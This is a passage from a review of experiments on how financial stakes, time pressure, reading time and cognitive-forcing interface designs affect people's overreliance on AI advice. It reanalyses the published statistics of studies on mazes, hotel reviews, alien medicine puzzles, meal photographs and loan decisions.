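The largest experiments on stakes support the findings of the maze studies. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, so the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. People could decline to answer any question.

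Three of their five experiments varied the stakes. Some people earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Others had no money at stake. The table shows the results for people who had access to the AI.

| How people got the AI's advice | Correct answers, no stakes | Correct answers, stakes | Declined, no stakes | Declined, stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
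| On request | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| On request, with a reminder of the stakes before each question | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Automatically, with the same reminder | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

Even these small stakes made people more accurate in all three experiments. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked less often, for example 4.5 times instead of 5.3 in six questions. Asking less often can't fully explain the improvement, because accuracy also rose when the advice appeared automatically and people could only choose whether to follow it.

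Financial stakes only partly reduced the harm. In the two experiments with advice on request, people without AI access answered between 27% and 33% of the questions correctly. They also declined to answer far more questions than people with access did, up to 41% when money was at stake.

People with money at stake weren't necessarily better at recognising wrong advice. The AI was almost always wrong, so they could have rejected its wrong advice out of general distrust. As in Johnson's experiment, the advice came without explanations.

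*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised participants' accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when the AI was wrong. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback improved their performance, but the AI still made them less accurate when it was wrong.

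*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of support for planning meals with diabetes, which its title describes as high-stakes decision-making. All 108 participants had the same task, so there was no low-stakes group to show how the stakes affected their judgements. Participants judged the AI's advice poorly. They abandoned 46% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong (94 of 203), and corrected only 42% of their wrong ones when it was right (200 of 481).

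### Why the results conflict

Chance is the simplest explanation for Johnson's result. His experiment is by far the smallest of these experiments on stakes, its main finding is borderline significant, and the film experiments, with about 400 people using AI in each, found the opposite. Without other evidence, it would be reasonable to wait for a replication before trying to explain the result. But Haduong and Smith found something similar in a larger sample, which is a reason to look for what the two studies have in common.

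In all of them, extra effort doesn't settle the question. Nothing about a hotel review proves that it is fake, and a Blocky's spine may look strongly bent to one person and slightly bent to another. In a maze, by contrast, a person who keeps going will find the exit, so the larger bonus could work even for people who saw no explanation, and a highlighted path made the AI's mistakes visible. In the cost-benefit formula, d is high for mazes and low for reviews and X-rays. When d is low, higher stakes make people look longer without making them much better informed.

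A low d explains why higher stakes might fail to reduce overreliance, but not why they would increase it. Johnson suggests several possible reasons, including uncertainty and a sense of shared responsibility. People who study an X-ray for longer may become less sure of their own view, which leaves the AI's recommendation as the only definite thing on the screen. This would also fit the hotel reviews. It fits the film questions less well, because people were very uncertain there too, yet higher stakes made them follow the AI less. They could also deal with doubt by declining to answer, but they gave more correct answers as well, so they can't just have replaced wrong answers with "I don't know".

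Shared responsibility means that people feel less to blame for a mistake if the AI made it too. That feeling might be more attractive when a wrong diagnosis could kill. In the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, people who held the AI more responsible switched to its wrong answers more often, though this was only a correlation. In Johnson's experiment, a wrong answer counted against the bonus even if the AI had suggested it, so any relief from blame would have to come from the story about the animals. Johnson changed the story and the bonus together, so an experiment that varied them separately would be needed to show whether the story had an effect of its own.

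Ease of verification is the best-supported of these ideas, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard the explanations were to check and overreliance changed as predicted. Researchers could test it directly by drawing measurements on the Blockies' X-rays, such as the angle of the spine next to the threshold for a symptom, so that a wrong diagnosis contradicts its own explanation. Higher stakes should then reduce overreliance when the measurements are shown but have little effect otherwise. If people with high stakes still accepted more wrong diagnoses when they could see the contradiction, difficulty in checking could not be the reason, and uncertainty about the X-ray would be an unlikely one.

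## Time limits and the time people choose to spend reading

A loan officer may skip an AI's explanation because they don't have time to read it, or because they would rather spend the time on something else. A log of how long the explanation stayed on the screen would look the same in both cases. Most experiments on time and AI advice set a time limit, but one team studied people who could take as long as they liked.

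### Prescribing medicine to aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and tranquilizers were the best medicine for an alien with thirst, bloating, a migraine and low blood pressure. Vitamins also worked but treated fewer of the symptoms. Workers scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for one that worked less well and 0 for a wrong one.

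The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation gave an intermediate step in the reasoning, for example that the alien had low blood pressure. People could check this against the rules fairly quickly, but doing so could show at most that the medicine would work, not that it was the best one. An inferior recommendation could therefore easily pass the check.

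Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together with the puzzle. Others chose a medicine first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without AI, and a smaller group had no AI at all. Seeing the advice first saves work, but people may then stay too close to the AI's answer, which psychologists call anchoring. People who choose first have their own answer to compare with the AI's.

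In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on the screen in every other shift. Among people who saw the AI's advice first, overreliance (giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior) rose from 51% without timers to 56% with them, but the change was not significant (p = .13). People who started without timers sped up when the timers appeared, and stayed fast in the next shift after the timers had gone. To avoid this carry-over, the researchers gave 316 new people a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

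| Second experiment | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

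Timers increased overreliance when the advice came first (p = .008), but the evidence that choosing first protects people from this is weaker. Overreliance rose by 8 points among people who chose first and by 18 points among those who saw the advice first, but the published standard errors give a 95% interval of about −7 to +27 points for that 10-point difference. Swaroop and colleagues base their conclusion on the two formats differing significantly with timers but not without them, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the effect of timers differed between formats.

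Accepting more bad advice wasn't necessarily a bad strategy. At 41 seconds per puzzle, a person gets through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with about 16 at 76 seconds. With advice first, the score per puzzle hardly falls, so the total score rises from roughly 12 to 22. The researchers had asked people to treat as many aliens as they could as well as to treat them correctly. Overreliance can therefore rise because people sensibly give up some accuracy to work faster, at least when an inferior medicine still does some good.

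The timers also didn't reduce the time available, since both groups had 20 minutes. If people ran over the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, the digits turned red and the count went negative, but there was no other consequence. So the experiment shows what people do when they feel hurried, but not what happens when they want to read an explanation and don't have time to finish it.

### Did early overreliance predict later overreliance?

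Swaroop and colleagues split people into a group that over-relied more and a group that over-relied less, and checked whether they stayed in the same group. In the second experiment, most did, both with timers (χ² = 16.1) and without (χ² = 19.6). These statistics imply that about two thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance. In the first experiment, behaviour in the opening shift also predicted behaviour in later shifts if the opening shift had timers, but not if it didn't (p = .64, with only 41 people).

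The researchers think an underlying trait may explain the stability. Part of it may instead come from the type of advice, which stayed the same for each person throughout. If the researchers split all the groups together into halves, people who always saw the advice first would tend to be in the upper half both times.

They also report that people who over-relied more answered faster. The reported correlations are −0.04 with timers and −0.02 without, both with p < .001. These figures are probably regression slopes, because correlations that small can't be significant with fewer than 140 people. The strength of the link is therefore unknown.

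In an exploratory analysis, the better format seemed to depend on the person. On hard puzzles with timers, people in the upper half scored about 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to choose first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. These figures come only from subsets of the mixed group, so they need testing in a new experiment before they can guide design.

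### Which answer comes first

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to look at a problem before giving their own answer from the time they then had to weigh the AI's suggestion. A single deadline combines these two periods. The problems involved spatial reasoning or estimating how many objects there were.

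Shortening the first period had different effects in the two tasks. The effect of the second period was clearer. People generally tended to keep their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion. This seems to contradict the alien experiment, in which hurried people agreed with the AI more.

Anchoring could explain both results. People who are short of time may keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they saw it first, or their own if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest this explanation in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* and cite a supporting study by Rastogi and colleagues. In that study, people saw an AI's prediction at the start and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time.

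One result from the alien experiment doesn't fit this pattern. People who gave their own answer first also over-relied on the AI slightly more when timed, although anchoring on that answer should have made them follow the AI less. The increase could be due to chance. The timers also rushed their first answer, and Cao and colleagues found that time pressure at that stage has no consistent effect.

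Time pressure may also make experts rely more on AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A timer ran for half the images, and the experts relied on the AI more for those. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, here meaning a tendency to accept the AI's figure because it resembled the expert's own earlier mistake, but it seemed to weaken that bias. The experts probably didn't remember their own estimates after two weeks, so the AI's figure may have been the only anchor available.

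### Deadlines with explanations on the screen

Haduong and Smith also set a deadline for some reviews in their hotel-review experiment. People earned the bonus on those reviews only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The deadline made people who read ChatGPT's explanations less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and more likely to switch when it was wrong (p < .01 for each). This is the most direct evidence that a deadline makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith conclude that stressed people relied on the AI more, but greater reliance alone would also have made them accept more correct advice.

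The loss may have come from rushing through the review itself. It's doubtful that rushing through the explanations caused it, since ChatGPT could have defended either answer and even a careful reader couldn't have learned much from them. People also didn't use all the time they had. They averaged 20 seconds per review under the 30-second limit, compared with 30 seconds in the other conditions.

Mastrianni and colleagues set a real time limit for 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians. Each watched twelve simulated cases of injured children, with about 90 seconds of commentary per case, and had to decide on treatments such as a blood transfusion no later than 30 seconds after the commentary ended. For some cases, a display collected the important findings as they came in. For others, when the commentary ended, the display also gave risk estimates and recommendations, a quarter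 of which were wrong.

Clinicians made better decisions when the AI gave them both findings and recommendations than when they worked without AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). Findings alone did not significantly improve their decisions. It is unclear how the recommendations helped, because decisions were about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right (p = .47), and clinicians corrected a wrong answer after only 15 of the 203 correct recommendations they saw.

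The time limit itself mattered little, because clinicians ran out of time in only 8 of 816 decisions. But in 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, about a third, they answered and moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared, even though they had up to half a minute left to read it.

### When nobody is hurrying

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), who also ran the Eurovision experiment, found the second kind of neglect by accident. Their study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, was meant to compare ways of presenting explanations. Participants saw data about 15 Portuguese university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. For each student, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

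The analysis covers 283 people from two rounds of data collection. In the first round, people saw either no explanation or a table with the important facts highlighted in red and green. The researchers had fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and chose highlights to match. In the second round, a working model made the suggestions, and people saw explanations of them as a bar chart or a text written by ChatGPT.

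Reading time was measured from when the AI's suggestion appeared to when the person gave a final answer. The median was 5.9 seconds, and in 45% of cases people took less than five seconds. The only text explanation reproduced in the paper is about 270 words long, which would take over a minute to read at four words a second.

In the second round, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to pick the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow the instruction. The researchers first took this to mean people weren't taking the task seriously. But these people had all already chosen the right answer for that student, and the AI had agreed with them. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

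In general, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. They took 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4.0 times as long with text.

### Reading time and changing one's mind

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time. They switched most often with the explanation formats that took longest. The paper describes people as 6.5 times as likely to switch with text as without an explanation, but 6.5 is an odds ratio. Someone who would switch 36% of the time without an explanation would switch 79% of the time with text, or about twice as often. The 6.5 also applies only to people without experience of AI. For those with experience, the interaction term lowers the odds ratio to about 1.8 (6.5 × 0.28). Text and bar charts appeared only in the second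 round, so the different AI system or participants in that round may account for some of the effect.

Once the statistical model accounts for format, reading time has little connection with switching (the odds ratio for a longer final decision is 1.13, interval 0.97 to 1.32). Time spent on the *first* answer is a better predictor. People who spent longer on it were less likely to give it up (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.70 to 0.97).

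Switching more often also didn't mean people were better at telling good advice from bad. Among people without experience of AI, those who read text explanations spent the longest on them and switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with experience of AI who read the same kind of text switched 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues didn't test these subgroup differences for significance.

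### Why seconds are a poor measure of thought

Final answers given within two seconds were right 75% of the time, while those that took more than 20 seconds were right 67% of the time. If reading time measured careful thought, the slower answers should have been right more often. As with the Blockies' X-rays, the extra time didn't necessarily do harm, because people probably spent it on the hardest cases.

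A very short look can be reasonable because the AI's agreement is itself informative. People's first answers were right 65.5% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the share of correct answers among the cases where they agreed would be

(0.655 × 0.73) / (0.655 × 0.73 + 0.345 × 0.27) ≈ 0.84

Seeing the AI agree therefore raises the chance that the person's answer is right from about 66% to 84% before they read any of the explanation. In the cost-benefit formula for checking, this lowers p, the chance of a mistake, while the effort of reading 270 words stays the same. People may also have done their thinking before they gave their first answer, which this measure leaves out. Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees is risky because people and the AI often make the same mistakes. Agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems, and the explanations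 people skip are the ones that might have exposed a shared error.

A long time is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect a long text, a difficult case, a distraction or a confused reader. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people responded most slowly after extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared, and their decisions were no more accurate. Across the groups with explanations, people followed the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Longer decisions were also associated with more overreliance when Johnson raised the stakes.

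Reading time is most useful for identifying people who didn't read the whole explanation, such as someone who spends three seconds on 270 words. It doesn't show whether people who spent longer, even three minutes, understood what they read. To test that, researchers would have to ask a question that people could answer only from the explanation.

### Ratings and decisions

Most of these studies measured people's decisions, not their opinions of the explanations. Studies that ask for ratings usually let people take their time. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) set no deadline. It added text written by a language model to technical charts about AI predictions, which raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points out of 5 and their trust in the predictions by 0.26.

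| Study | Time pressure | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Timers without a penalty | Chose medicines |
| Cao and colleagues | Limited time before or after the AI's suggestion | Solved problems |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Timer for half the images | Estimated tumour cells |
| Haduong and Smith | No bonus after 30 seconds | Judged reviews |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Cut-off after each case | Chose treatments, then ranked kinds of AI support |
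| Spillner and colleagues | None | Predicted students' results |
| Truss and colleagues | None | Rated understanding and trust |
| Ahn and colleagues | Imagined, in the driving scenario | Ranked explanations |

None of these studies had people rate an explanation under a real deadline and compared their ratings with those of people who had more time. The study of clinicians came closest. They preferred findings with recommendations to no AI support (p = .049), but they ranked types of display after the last case, and all of them had worked under a time limit. So there is some evidence that time pressure changes whether people follow advice, but almost none on whether it changes how much they value an explanation or how well they notice that one is empty.

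### Time as opportunity

The MOA model treats time as part of opportunity, separate from motivation and ability. This works for the time available to a person, but how much of it they spend reading also depends on whether reading seems worthwhile. A researcher who takes short reading times as evidence that people lacked opportunity may have measured motivation instead.

Available time isn't a pure measure of opportunity either, because the time a reader needs depends on the text. Ten seconds is plenty for "your repayments take up 48% of your income and our limit is 40%", at least for a reader who knows what the limit is for, but it is not enough for 270 words about unemployment rates and a mother's occupation. A person with less knowledge needs more time for the same text, so opportunity partly depends on ability.

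Timers can also change motivation. In the study where participants played doctors treating aliens, the timers did not reduce the time available, but they signalled that speed mattered, and some participants kept working quickly after the timers were removed. An experiment meant to vary only the opportunity to read an explanation would do better to remove the explanation from the screen after a few seconds, without a countdown or a bonus for speed, and to compare informative explanations with uninformative ones of the same length.

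Which remedy is likely to work also depends on this distinction. If the loan officer wants to read the explanations but doesn't have time, shorter explanations or fewer files should help. If the officer skips them because the AI keeps giving the expected answer, more time may change very little.

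## Enjoyment of thinking and designs that force it

If a loan officer skips the AI's explanations by choice, the bank could redesign the software so that the officer has to think before seeing or accepting the AI's answer. This approach, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt doctors' snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried it with AI explanations in *To Trust or to Think* and split their results by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

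### Swapping ingredients

People in the experiment looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised in the photograph and showed how much each of four replacements would reduce the carbohydrate and how similar it would taste.

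The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Each time, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so it suggested removing another that contained little. If it missed the rice, for example, rice would not be on its list. A careful reader could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph, which makes these explanations easier to check than ChatGPT's reasons for calling a hotel review fake.

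| Design | Type | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Baseline | People saw only the photograph and the lists |
| Explanation | Ordinary | The suggestion and explanation appeared with the photograph |
| Uncertainty | Ordinary | The same, plus the AI's percentage confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | Forcing | People had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation |
| Update | Forcing | People answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer |
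| Wait | Forcing | A message said the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds |

The researchers recruited 260 online workers in the US. They dropped 49 who kept removing ingredients that weren't on the plate, and 12 who saw only designs that the paper doesn't cover. The remaining 199 each used two designs, with twelve scored meals per design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the main results combine them.

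| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed some other ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% (p = .003). But people who used these designs still found the right ingredient much less often than people without AI. For the whole answer, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

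Averaged over all the meals, forcing made no difference, with 57% of people's removals correct compared with 56% for the ordinary designs. The reason is probably that people also rejected more of the AI's good advice. The AI was right about 75% of the meals, so the published averages imply that people removed the right ingredient on those meals at these rates:

- ordinary designs: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 72%
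- forcing designs: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 67%.

When the design forced them to think, people followed correct advice about 5 percentage points less often (67% rather than 72%) and wrong advice 16 points less often (48% rather than 64%). The gap between the two rates grew from 8 points to 19, which suggests that people became somewhat better at judging the advice as well as more suspicious of it. They gained little overall because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

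### What people thought of the forcing designs

On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these differences was significant. They found the task about equally difficult with both types of design.

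Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The averages don't fully support this, because the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly in either overreliance or ratings. The conclusion also relies on correlations showing that people who trusted the AI less and liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. But a trusting person is likely to follow more wrong advice with any design, so these correlations may reflect differences between people as well as between designs.

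Even a mild dislike could matter over months of use, because people can often switch off a feature that slows them down or learn to click through it. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only for the few decisions where it is likely to help, such as when the AI is uncertain.

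Designs that force people to think may also fail in harder settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

### Who gained from having to think?

Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition with four questions and split people at the median score. They worried that designs that force thinking might mainly help people who already enjoy it, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else. The table's figures for correct advice are estimates, made by applying the same calculation as before to each half of the sample.

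| Need for cognition | Design | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Ordinary | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| High | Forcing | 81% | 57% | 24 points |
| Low | Ordinary | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Low | Forcing | 50% | 37% | 13 points |

With ordinary explanations, people who enjoyed thinking accepted more wrong advice than the others (77% against 50%), which one would not expect from the ELM. But the others weren't necessarily more sceptical. When the AI was wrong, they made mistakes of their own on 38% of meals, compared with 16% for people who enjoyed thinking. Some of them may have known less about food or paid less attention to the AI.

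Forcing reduced overreliance by 20 points among high scorers (p = .004) and by 13 points among low scorers (not significant). The paper concludes that high scorers benefited more, but it tests the effect in each group separately, not whether the two effects differ. The 95% interval for the 7-point difference, calculated from the published statistics, is about −14 to +28 points. High scorers also improved more at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement (9 points against 3), but the interval for that difference is about −2 to +14 points. Forcing may well help high scorers more, but this experiment is much stronger evidence that it helps on average.

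People who scored high on enjoyment of thinking trusted the AI less with the forcing designs than with the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89) and liked the system less (3.44 against 3.75). Low scorers rated both kinds about the same. This is surprising, because one might expect people who enjoy thinking to mind forcing less. But they may have trusted the AI less because they caught more of its mistakes, in which case their lower trust was reasonable.

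### Learning as a sign of thought

People who reject wrong advice haven't necessarily read the explanation. If they answered before seeing the advice, they may just be reluctant to change their answer. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) therefore tested whether people learned from the explanations in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* They call this incidental learning because people pick up knowledge while trying to do something else. If people remember and apply an explanation later, they must have given it some thought.

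Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. The quiz had three questions on each of eight facts, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. The first question measured what people already knew, and the second came with some form of help. The third came without help and tested whether they had learned the fact. The AI was always right, although participants read that it could make mistakes.

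The researchers measured learning as a share of the improvement still possible:

c = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who improves from 50% to 75% has a score of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. When a person's percentage falls, the formula divides the change by the first percentage instead. Each of the three experiments used a different form of AI help. Everyone also answered some questions without AI and then saw whether they were right, either with or without an explanation.

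| Form of AI help | People | Learning with AI help | Learning with right-or-wrong feedback | Learning with feedback and an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation alone | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers while they had it, but only an explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than right-or-wrong feedback did. People who read that avocados contain a lot of fat still had to use that fact to choose a meal, whereas people who saw a recommendation could just accept it. The explanations were good enough to teach people, since the same wording worked well as feedback after an answer.

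An explanation alone and a recommendation with an explanation were tested in separate experiments with different people, so the comparison between them is indirect. Compared with right-or-wrong feedback, the explanation alone added 0.20 to learning and the combination added 0.02. The published tests imply standard errors of roughly 0.05 to 0.06 for gains like these, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. But most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers who wanted to see their own results, while most in the third were paid workers. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with volunteers and reached the same conclusions, so the difference in participants is less of a concern.

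The screens also differed in their green arrows, which pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other two designs. The arrows may have caused some of the extra learning by drawing attention to the explanation. An experiment could settle this by keeping the arrows identical and randomly assigning whether people see the recommendation.

Answering first, the design called "update" in the meal-photograph experiment, led to no detectable extra learning in the quiz. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who answer first may reflect more on what they already know and trust their own judgement, without combining it with the AI's information. If so, a forcing design can reduce overreliance even when people take in very little of the explanation. That might be enough for a bank that wants its officers to catch errors, but a bank that wants them to learn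 from the system would do better to show them the relevant facts without a recommendation. Because the AI was always right, the quiz can't show whether people would notice a wrong explanation presented without a recommendation.

Gajos and Mamykina also split participants by need for cognition, combining the third experiment with its repeat. Among people who saw explanations alone, high scorers learned more than low scorers (0.39 against 0.26, p = .02), but the two groups didn't differ significantly with either kind of feedback. As in the meal-photograph experiment, the paper compares significant results with non-significant ones instead of testing whether the high scorers' advantage was larger with AI explanations than with feedback.

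### Does need for cognition hold up as a moderator?

Some later studies also found that people who enjoy thinking gain more. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations, which leave people some of the work to do, in two experiments with 264 and 210 people. Participants who scored high on enjoyment of thinking gained more from explanations. Similarly, in the psychiatric study that *AI Watchdog* cites, forcing failed particularly among low scorers.

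Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found no such advantage. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, each described by eleven attributes. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four more saw all of this plus an explanation. The explanations showed similar applicants, the weight of each attribute, an if-then rule or changes that would have reversed the decision.

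High and low scorers didn't differ significantly in accuracy (p = .78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = .47). The estimate for accuracy is fairly precise. If low scorers were right half the time, the 95% interval for high scorers would run from about 46% to 56%. Both groups ranked the loan details as most important, the explanation second and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Cau and Spano had expected low scorers to put the explanation last.

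However, this analysis tested whether high scorers did better than low scorers when both had explanations, not whether explanations helped high scorers more. Suppose explanations raise high scorers' accuracy from 50% to 60% and leave low scorers' at 60%. The two groups would then be equally accurate with explanations, although only the high scorers had benefited.

The task may also have given careful thinkers little chance to do better. According to the paper's figures for each application, people with AI help agreed with the AI on 77% of the cases where it was wrong and 69% of those where it was right. They couldn't tell good advice from bad, despite a bonus of 12 pence for each correct decision, which Cau and Spano say made the task high-stakes.

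### A result that reverses

The same researchers did find a difference in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which reanalysed data from the loan study and a study of job applications, with 242 people in total. They compared local explanations, which show how much each attribute contributed to one decision, with what they call model-centric explanations, which use rules or describe how the AI behaves in general. The distinction is less clear for the loans, because the if-then rules also applied to the individual application.

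When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, local explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among those with a high need (p = .041 for the interaction). Cau and Spano suggest that concrete details help people with a low need for cognition to resist the AI, while those with a high need think about the explanation and persuade themselves that the AI's answer is right. This is possible, since Petty and Cacioppo warned that careful thinking can be biased.

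But the evidence is weak. The analysis uses only 133 decisions, fewer than one per person, and the 95% interval for the interaction's odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 25. The fall among low scorers isn't significant on its own (p = .10), and the coefficients imply that the rise among high scorers isn't either.

The published percentages are also inconsistent:

| Share who copied the AI's wrong answer | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
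| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the paper's text | 28% falling to 11% | 17% rising to about 24% |
| Implied by the paper's coefficients, for job applications | 81% falling to 62% | 67% rising to 80% |

The directions match but the levels differ greatly. In the loan study, 72% of people copied the AI on the one application where it was wrong and had low confidence, so the figures in the text look too low. The paper also describes need for cognition as a median split in one place, a standardised score in another and "binary NFC tails" in a third. These could give different results, especially with so few decisions. This finding doesn't justify hiding local explanations from people who enjoy thinking.

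### Other personality traits

Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, measured five broad personality traits in 149 people, along with age, gender, education and experience with AI, but not need for cognition. Participants guessed whether people in a 1994 US census had earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and a chart of its reasons. The researchers chose eight cases that were close calls for the AI, which was right about four of them.

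The researchers found almost no associations when they tested personality, demographics and experience separately using linear models, which assume that an outcome rises or falls steadily with a trait. Using models that allow curved relationships, they linked conscientiousness to how much people's confidence changed once they had AI help. They also linked better scores on a test of AI knowledge to fewer inappropriate responses to the advice, meaning switching to a wrong answer or failing to switch to a right one.

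Khadar and colleagues present the second set of results as exploratory. Flexible models can fit chance patterns, and the researchers tried several combinations of traits and outcomes. They also excluded people who scored below half marks on the knowledge test, who might have found the charts hardest. As in the study by Nimmo and colleagues, everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the results can't show whether traits change the explanation's effect.

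### Why the studies disagree

Splitting people at the median wastes information because it treats someone just above the median the same as the keenest thinker in the sample, and differently from someone just below it. If a trait follows a bell curve, a median split keeps only √(2/π) ≈ 80% of its correlation with an outcome, which loses about as much precision as discarding 36% of the participants. The median also varies between samples, so someone who counts as a keen thinker among paid workers might count as a reluctant one among volunteers who take nutrition quizzes for fun.

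Small samples are a bigger obstacle. If forcing reduces overreliance by 7 points more in high scorers than in low scorers, as the meal-photograph experiment estimated, an experiment with the same design would need roughly 3,600 people, about 18 times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the full range of scores might cut that to about 2,300. Studies with around 200 or 300 people will usually miss an interaction this small, and those that detect it risk exaggerating it, as the photocopier experiment may have.

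The tasks also differ. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition matters less as a task gets more complex, which would fit the ELM, since motivation shouldn't help people who lack the ability to judge the advice. Most people know something about food and can easily see that an ingredient is missing from a list, whereas hardly anyone in the loan study had experience approving loans. Cau and Spano also note that Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence of an interaction between need for cognition and explanations in hard mazes. But a highlighted path through a wall is also easy to see if one looks, so complexity can't be the whole explanation.

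Alternatively, the trait may matter mainly when people have to do something to get or use an explanation. Cau and Spano cite two experiments by Millecamp and colleagues on choosing music. In the first, listeners had to open the explanations themselves, and doing so made low scorers more confident in their playlists and high scorers less confident. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and the trait had no detectable effect on how people perceived them. The nutrition quiz also fits this idea, because an explanation without a recommendation leaves the reader with some work to do.

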